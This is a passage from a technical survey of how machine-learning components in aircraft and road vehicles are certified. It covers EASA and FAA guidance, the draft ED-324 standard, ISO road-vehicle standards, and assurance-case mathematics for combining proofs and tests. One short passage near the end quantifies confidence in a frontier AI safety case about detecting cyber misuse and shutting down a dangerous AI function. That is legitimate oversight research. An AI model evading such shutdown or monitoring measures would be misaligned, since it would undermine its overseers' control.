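EASA's current guidance is in the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 of which appeared in March 2024. These levels describe the role of people and are separate from assurance levels A to E. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 it cooperates with one and can take some decisions under supervision. At Level 3, it works with little or no human intervention.

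EASA can apply the paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions, even though the paper isn't a regulation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), and only for components below assurance levels A and B. The limit on assurance levels would probably exclude the collision avoidance networks that researchers study most, since Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory from such a system could lead to a catastrophe.

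On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03, a concept paper that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and symbolic AI (using explicit rules and knowledge). The paper is still a proposal, and EASA invited comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current AI roadmap.

A separate rulemaking task, RMT.0742, is meant to produce binding rules and also responds to the European Union's AI Act. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI, in November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's conference paper for September 2026 lists only the first proposal among its recent work. Developers can therefore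 use the proposals to prepare, but can't treat compliance with them as an approval.

The industry standard is also late. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its US-based partner SAE International are writing ED-324/ARP6983, a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. In October 2026, the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group, still listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December. Supporting documents, including worked use cases, should follow in mid-2027.

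The draft covers non-adaptive networks trained by supervised learning, up to assurance level C. Developers can't use it if the safety assessment requires a higher level, and the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B. A later issue is planned to cover reinforcement learning.

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. The best-known is Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function as a low-risk trial at assurance level D because it only advises the pilot.

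Collins submitted a description of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process, along with test results on its accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which records how the company may show compliance for a novel design. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proofs in Collins's evidence. That fits the approach Cofer outlined in 2023, in which developers can treat level D software as a black box and test it against its requirements. The case shows that the FAA can accept a neural network under existing procedures, but it offers little guidance for components whose failure could kill people.

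Cofer also outlined a route up to level A for simple networks with a few numerical inputs of known range. Developers would justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense tests. An FAA-sponsored report from July 2026 explores how to argue for the safety of a neural network that aligns an aircraft with the runway, and states that the approach needs further work. Neither is an accepted procedure for level A.

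The FAA has objected that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the deployed product. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics that developers should specify and demonstrate:

- how closely the model agrees with the data that define its task
- how it behaves inside and outside its ODD
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
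- how much its output changes when an input changes
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The objection is partly right, because a team can document every training run and still produce a network that turns the wrong way. Tests of the finished program can estimate its expected error, and proofs can bound its sensitivity, whichever process produced it. But some evidence about the program depends on the process. A low measured error means little if test images leaked into the training data, and nobody can detect every leak by examining the program. Regulators therefore need evidence about both, and a standard could give more weight to the program while still requiring records of the process.

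### Road vehicles and the robustness standard

Standards for road vehicles divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. It applies, for example, if a memory error corrupts the weights of a pedestrian detector. It grades hazards from A to D, with D the most severe, which is the reverse of the order used in aviation. For conventional software units, it recommends formal verification at grades C and D, although it recommends other methods more strongly.

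A detector can also miss a pedestrian in low sun while every part works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when the design is inadequate for the situation or people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. It requires developers to reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Directed searches in simulation suit the search for unknown scenarios well. Proofs can help with known scenarios that engineers can express in numbers, such as a range of braking distances, but a verifier checks only the conditions it is given and won't reveal a scenario that engineers left out, such as a pedestrian in a costume.

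ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It covers the development of data sets and models, as well as monitoring in use. If a detector misses wheelchair users because the training data contained none, developers would trace the fault to the data and repeat the affected steps, much as in the W-shaped process. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the evaluation of a whole autonomous product. Developers must present an assurance case and keep it up to date with operating experience, but they can choose their own mix of tests and proofs.

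These documents overlap less than one might expect from their subjects. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared seven standards and guidelines, including UL 4600 and EASA's concept paper, with the objectives then planned for the aviation standard. Only three of the seven covered more than half of those objectives. A company therefore can't assume that evidence prepared for a car will satisfy an aviation authority. A low score doesn't make a document worse for its own purpose, though, because the comparison measured only coverage of the aviation objectives.

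ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is narrower and applies to any industry. It explains how to choose and use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including how to state properties such as stability. According to slides that EASA published, Numalis, one of the MLEAP partners, edits ISO/IEC standards on AI robustness, so the two efforts share some expertise. The standard helps developers describe what they have proved in terms that others will recognise. Developers can't learn from it how large a disturbance their sensors will produce. If they prove robustness for changes of 5% but dirt on a lens causes changes of 20%, the proof doesn't cover a dirty lens, even if they followed the method correctly.

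## Combining the evidence into one safety claim

Developers who follow one of these processes produce proofs, failure counts, error tables and reviews, and a regulator has to make one decision from all of them. Developers usually organise this material into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

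An assurance case has a top claim, for example that a collision avoidance network gives a dangerous advisory for at most 1 in 50,000 inputs. An argument derives the top claim from smaller claims, each supported by evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a stricter form of assurance case, because conventional ones had worked poorly for autonomous systems based on machine learning. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains the vocabulary of Assurance 2.0, in which a side claim is an extra assumption or justification that supports a step of the argument, and a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

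The table gives a short chain for the network, in which a verifier has proved a property for a region P of the inputs.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Inside P, the network never gives a dangerous advisory | A proof with a checkable certificate | The specification leaves out some dangerous advisories |
| Outside P, it gives one for at most 1 in 1,000 inputs | 3,000 independent tests without a failure | The test oracle accepts some wrong outputs |
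| At most 2% of inputs in use fall outside P | Flight records | Traffic has changed since the recordings |

The argument is that every input lies either inside or outside P, so the overall failure probability is the sum of the failure probabilities in the two regions, each weighted by the probability that an input falls there. One side claim is that the program on the aircraft behaves like the verified model.

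*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates what the evidence is from what it means. A test log can show that a network passed 3,000 tests, but the conclusion that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000 inputs also depends on the statistics, the independence of the tests and the oracle. Assessors should therefore examine that inference separately.

### A proof for 98% of use

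By the binomial bound, 3,000 independent failure-free tests outside P put the failure probability there below about 0.001 with 95% confidence. If the proof holds, the network never fails inside P, and the total is at most

0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000. Without the proof, testers would need about 150,000 failure-free runs to support the same figure. That is 50 times as many, because the proof leaves only one fiftieth of use to test.

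Testing only outside P leaves fewer tests to run and judge, but it may not reduce the number of recordings needed. Only 1 in 50 recorded inputs falls outside P, so collecting 3,000 natural examples still takes about 150,000 recordings. A simulator can generate such examples directly if it is realistic in that region.

The calculation assumes that the 98% is known. If traffic changes and 4% of inputs fall outside P, the result doubles to 0.00004, even if the proof and the test results still hold. The calculation also treats 0.001 as the failure probability, when it is only an upper limit with 95% confidence.

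### A 1% chance that the proof is void

A wrong specification, a bug in the verifier or a rounding difference can make a proof void. Suppose the assessors put the chance of this at 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the overall risk as

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok),

where P(ok) is the probability that the argument is correct, and the other two terms are the risks if it is and if it isn't. Here P(ok) is 0.99 and R(ok) is 0.00002. If nobody has tested the network inside P, the assessors have no evidence about how it behaves there without a valid proof. The cautious assumption is that it always fails, which makes R about 0.0098, roughly 490 times the original figure. A real network would hardly fail every time, but the assessors need evidence for any smaller number.

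Another 3,000 failure-free tests, this time inside P, would provide it. R(not ok) then falls to 0.001, and R to about 0.00003. This takes 6,000 tests altogether, compared with about 100,000 to reach the same figure by testing alone. However, the calculation assumes that the fault in the proof doesn't also affect the tests.

The 1% figure is also a judgement. If an independent checker confirmed 299 randomly chosen proofs by the same tool, assessors could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the tool's proofs are invalid, although a checker can't detect a wrong specification.

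### Two legs for one claim

When tests and a proof cover the same inputs, they form two "legs" of an argument for the same claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this to using diverse designs to make systems reliable. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, report that a British defence standard suggested one leg based on proof and another on statistical testing.

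Doubt is 1 minus confidence. If the legs are independent, their doubts multiply:

doubt in the claim = doubt after testing × doubt after proof.

In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing alone leaves 5% doubt and static analysis alone (checking code without running it) leaves 10%. Multiplying the two gives 0.5% doubt after both. If the static analysis removes only doubts that testing has already removed, the doubt stays at 5%.

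They then multiply the combined confidence, 99.5%, by the confidence that the legs are independent. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too pessimistic, because the tests still support the claim even if the legs are dependent.

Dependence is likely when the oracle for the tests and the specification for the proof come from the same requirements. Suppose there is a 2% chance that these requirements are wrong, which would make both legs worthless. If they are right, each leg has a 3% chance of being misleading for its own reasons. Each leg alone then leaves about 4.9% doubt, and multiplying the two figures gives 0.24%. The correct figure is nearly nine times as large:

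0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.021, or 2.1%.

Almost all of this comes from the shared requirements, so a third leg based on them would barely help.

Sharing a dataset has the same effect. For example, developers may use one set of recordings for training, testing and estimating the operational profile. If the recordings contain no wheelchair users, neither the tests nor the estimated profile will reveal that the network fails to detect them.

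Littlewood and Wright modelled such dependencies with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertain quantities influence which others. In their model, S is the system's true failure probability, Z is whether the specification is correct, O is whether the oracle is correct, and T and V are the results of testing and verification. The probabilities combine as

P(S, Z, O, T, V) = P(S, Z) × P(O | Z) × P(T | S, O) × P(V | S, Z),

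where the vertical bar means "given". The term P(O | Z) links the oracle to the specification. Confidence is the probability that S is below 0.001, given that the tests found no failures and the proof succeeded. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third of what testing alone had left. An independent leg with only 67% confidence would have done the same.

Bloomfield and Rushby used a similar model, with invented probabilities, to find the weakest part of an argument based on testing. In the model, an incorrect system passed the tests 33% of the time, partly because the oracle was poor. Requiring a specification that was easy to test against reduced this to 13%.

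### When a successful proof lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that even an entirely favourable result from a second leg can reduce confidence in a claim. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 projects, 90% of the networks are good and 10% of the specifications are too weak to rule out dangerous behaviour. With a correct specification, all good networks and 1% of bad ones pass the tests, and a verifier proves that 30% of the good networks and none of the bad ones meet the specification. With a weak specification, every network passes the tests because the test oracle is equally weak, and the verifier succeeds on 90% of them because the property is easy to prove.

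| Specification | Network | Projects | Pass the tests | Pass the tests and the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Good | 8,100 | 8,100 | 2,430 |
| Correct | Bad | 900 | 9 | 0 |
| Too weak | Good | 900 | 900 | 810 |
| Too weak | Bad | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Of the 9,109 networks that pass the tests, 109 (1.2%) are bad. Of the 3,330 that also have a proof, 90 (2.7%) are bad. The proof lowers confidence because weak specifications are much easier to satisfy. Networks with weak specifications make up 11% of those that pass the tests and 27% of those that also have a proof.

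Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this happens when experts judge real systems. Developers can guard against it by trying to prove that a deliberately faulty network has the property. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues found the gap in IronFleet's specification in a similar way.

### The probability of perfection

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses systems that combine a complex component with a simple one. The work grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two channels. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and its required failure probability was at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup channel is hard-wired and much simpler. Either channel can shut down the reactor.

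A channel this simple might contain no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Let p(A) be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p(B) the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. If the simple channel is perfect, the system can't fail. If it isn't, they assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex one does. Then

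P(system fails) ≤ p(A) × p(B).

Engineers usually can't multiply the failure probabilities of two channels, because some inputs are difficult for both. Here they can multiply p(A) by p(B), because whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't depend on the input. Once both values are known, a failure of the complex channel on one input doesn't change the probability that the simple channel is perfect.

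In practice, assessors don't know these values exactly, and one doubt about the requirements may affect their estimates of both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A) × P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the assessors' estimates. With 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P(A) and 10⁻² for P(B), the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing P(B) to 10⁻⁴ through a more thorough proof would only halve this, because C stays the same. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, which leaves room for such shared faults.

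In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer computed the correct commands but couldn't send them. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored that device's alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of how to judge whether a fuel computer is healthy. The same mistake affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer.

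They also describe a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that doesn't require independent beliefs. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that p(A) is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p(B) is below 10⁻⁴. They can then be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The rule doesn't limit how high that probability could be in the remaining 15% of cases.

A valid proof is evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P(B) between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

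The neural network could be the complex channel, and a verified monitor and fallback could be the simple channel. If the network mishandles 1 in 1,000 dangerous situations, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor or fallback has a fault, multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 100,000. But if both channels rely on the same camera, the chance that the camera misses the danger belongs in C and may be much larger than that product.

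### Worst-case beliefs after testing

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only the beliefs they can defend and calculate the worst result consistent with those beliefs.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who makes a claim without being certain of it. If the expert has doubt x that the failure probability is at most y, the worst case is that it equals y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. Therefore

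P(failure on the next input) ≤ x + (1 − x)y.

For an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.00001, the limit is about 0.01. As with the untested proof, nearly all of this limit comes from the doubt, which here is 1%.

Tests help by making high failure rates implausible. Let θ be the probability that a proof is valid, so that the network never fails in the proved region. The assessors assume nothing about the failure rate if the proof is void. After n failure-free tests in that region,

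P(failure on the next input there) ≤ (1 − θ) / (θen),

where e is about 2.718. To see why, suppose the proof is void and the true failure probability is q. The chance of n passes followed by a failure is (1 − q)ⁿq. If q is high, the tests would probably have found a failure, and if q is very low, the next input will probably be safe too. The worst value is 1/(n + 1), which makes the chance about 1/(en) when n is large. The assessors multiply this by the 1 − θ chance that the proof is void, then divide by the chance of passing all the tests, which is at least θ.

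With θ = 0.99 and n = 3,000, the limit is about 0.0000012. The earlier calculation multiplied the same 0.01 doubt by 0.001 to get 0.00001, which is about eight times too high because it treated a 95% limit as the actual failure rate.

If θ is 0, the formula gives no limit, so assessors need another prior belief about the unproved region. For example, if they can justify 90% confidence that the failure probability there is at most 0.0001, the worst case after 3,000 failure-free tests is about 0.00011. That is far below the 0.001 in the worked example, but much of the improvement comes from the assumed 90% confidence.

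### Attempts with learned components

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies the conservative approach to neural networks. It combines partial prior knowledge from development and verification with operational data to calculate a worst-case prediction, such as the chance that the system will handle a given number of future demands without failing.

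*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) combines robustness results with the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the underlying formula as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs on which the network is wrong. The worked example does this with two regions. With more regions, assessors can multiply each region's failure probability by its share of use and add the results, but images have far too many possible regions to cover them all.

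Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any learned model for a real-world application could be perfect, because failures are too easy to find. Their argument is convincing for image networks, but less so for a small network such as HCAS with its Safety Net, which developers have checked against the score table at every grid point.

Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a runtime monitor that compares each new input with recorded behaviour. The monitor groups similar records into boxes and accepts the network's answer only if the new case falls into a box of good behaviour. Statistical bounds limit the error within each box and the chance that a new input falls outside every box. They leave combining these bounds into one guarantee to future work, and report no measured failure rate for a complete system.

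Researchers have also put numbers on their confidence in safety cases for the most advanced general AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby rework an example in which a developer must take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect a new kind of cyber attack, update the safety case and then shut the system down. The estimated confidence in these three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, respectively. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so confidence in the whole claim is their product, about 22%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes from a case about cyber misuse that high confidence in the individual claims would be very hard to reach, but several diverse arguments for the same claim might help.

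### Disputes over numerical confidence

Critics object that such numbers look more precise than they are, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this can be dangerous. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. Verbal estimates can mislead too, as when officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

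The calculations can also give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods and constructed examples of this. In some, one weak claim barely lowers the average because the many others are strong. If 19 claims have 95% confidence and another has 5%, the average is still 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they check an argument's logic before calculating anything, and would reject this one because of its weak claim. A claim with 60% confidence might survive that check, so assessors should also look at the individual figures.

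Another objection is that the result can depend on how the argument is divided. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten claims of 95% raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. Weighting each claim by its share of use is a better safeguard, because splitting a region doesn't change its total share.

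In a third example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid such a small drop by multiplying the result by the confidence in the list, which would reduce it to 0.009%. But multiplying the confidence in every claim would give only 36% for twenty claims with 95% confidence each. Adding their doubts would give 100%, leaving no confidence at all. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations and now reserve them for special cases.

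Few practitioners have adopted such methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a study in which at most two of 19 practitioners named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the alternative of reporting how many identified doubts the developers have resolved, such as 18 out of 20. This avoids invented probabilities, but it counts a trivial doubt the same as a serious one.

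Standards also differ on statistical evidence of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as how often developers find defects, because its drafters had no confidence in the available methods.

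Bloomfield and Rushby mainly recommend using numbers to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would help most. The worked example can be used this way even if readers doubt the 1% chance of a void proof. Testing the proved region is worthwhile whether that chance is 0.1% or 10%. The 3,000 tests inside P reduce the risk from about 0.001 to 0.00002 in the first case and from about 0.1 to 0.0001 in the second.
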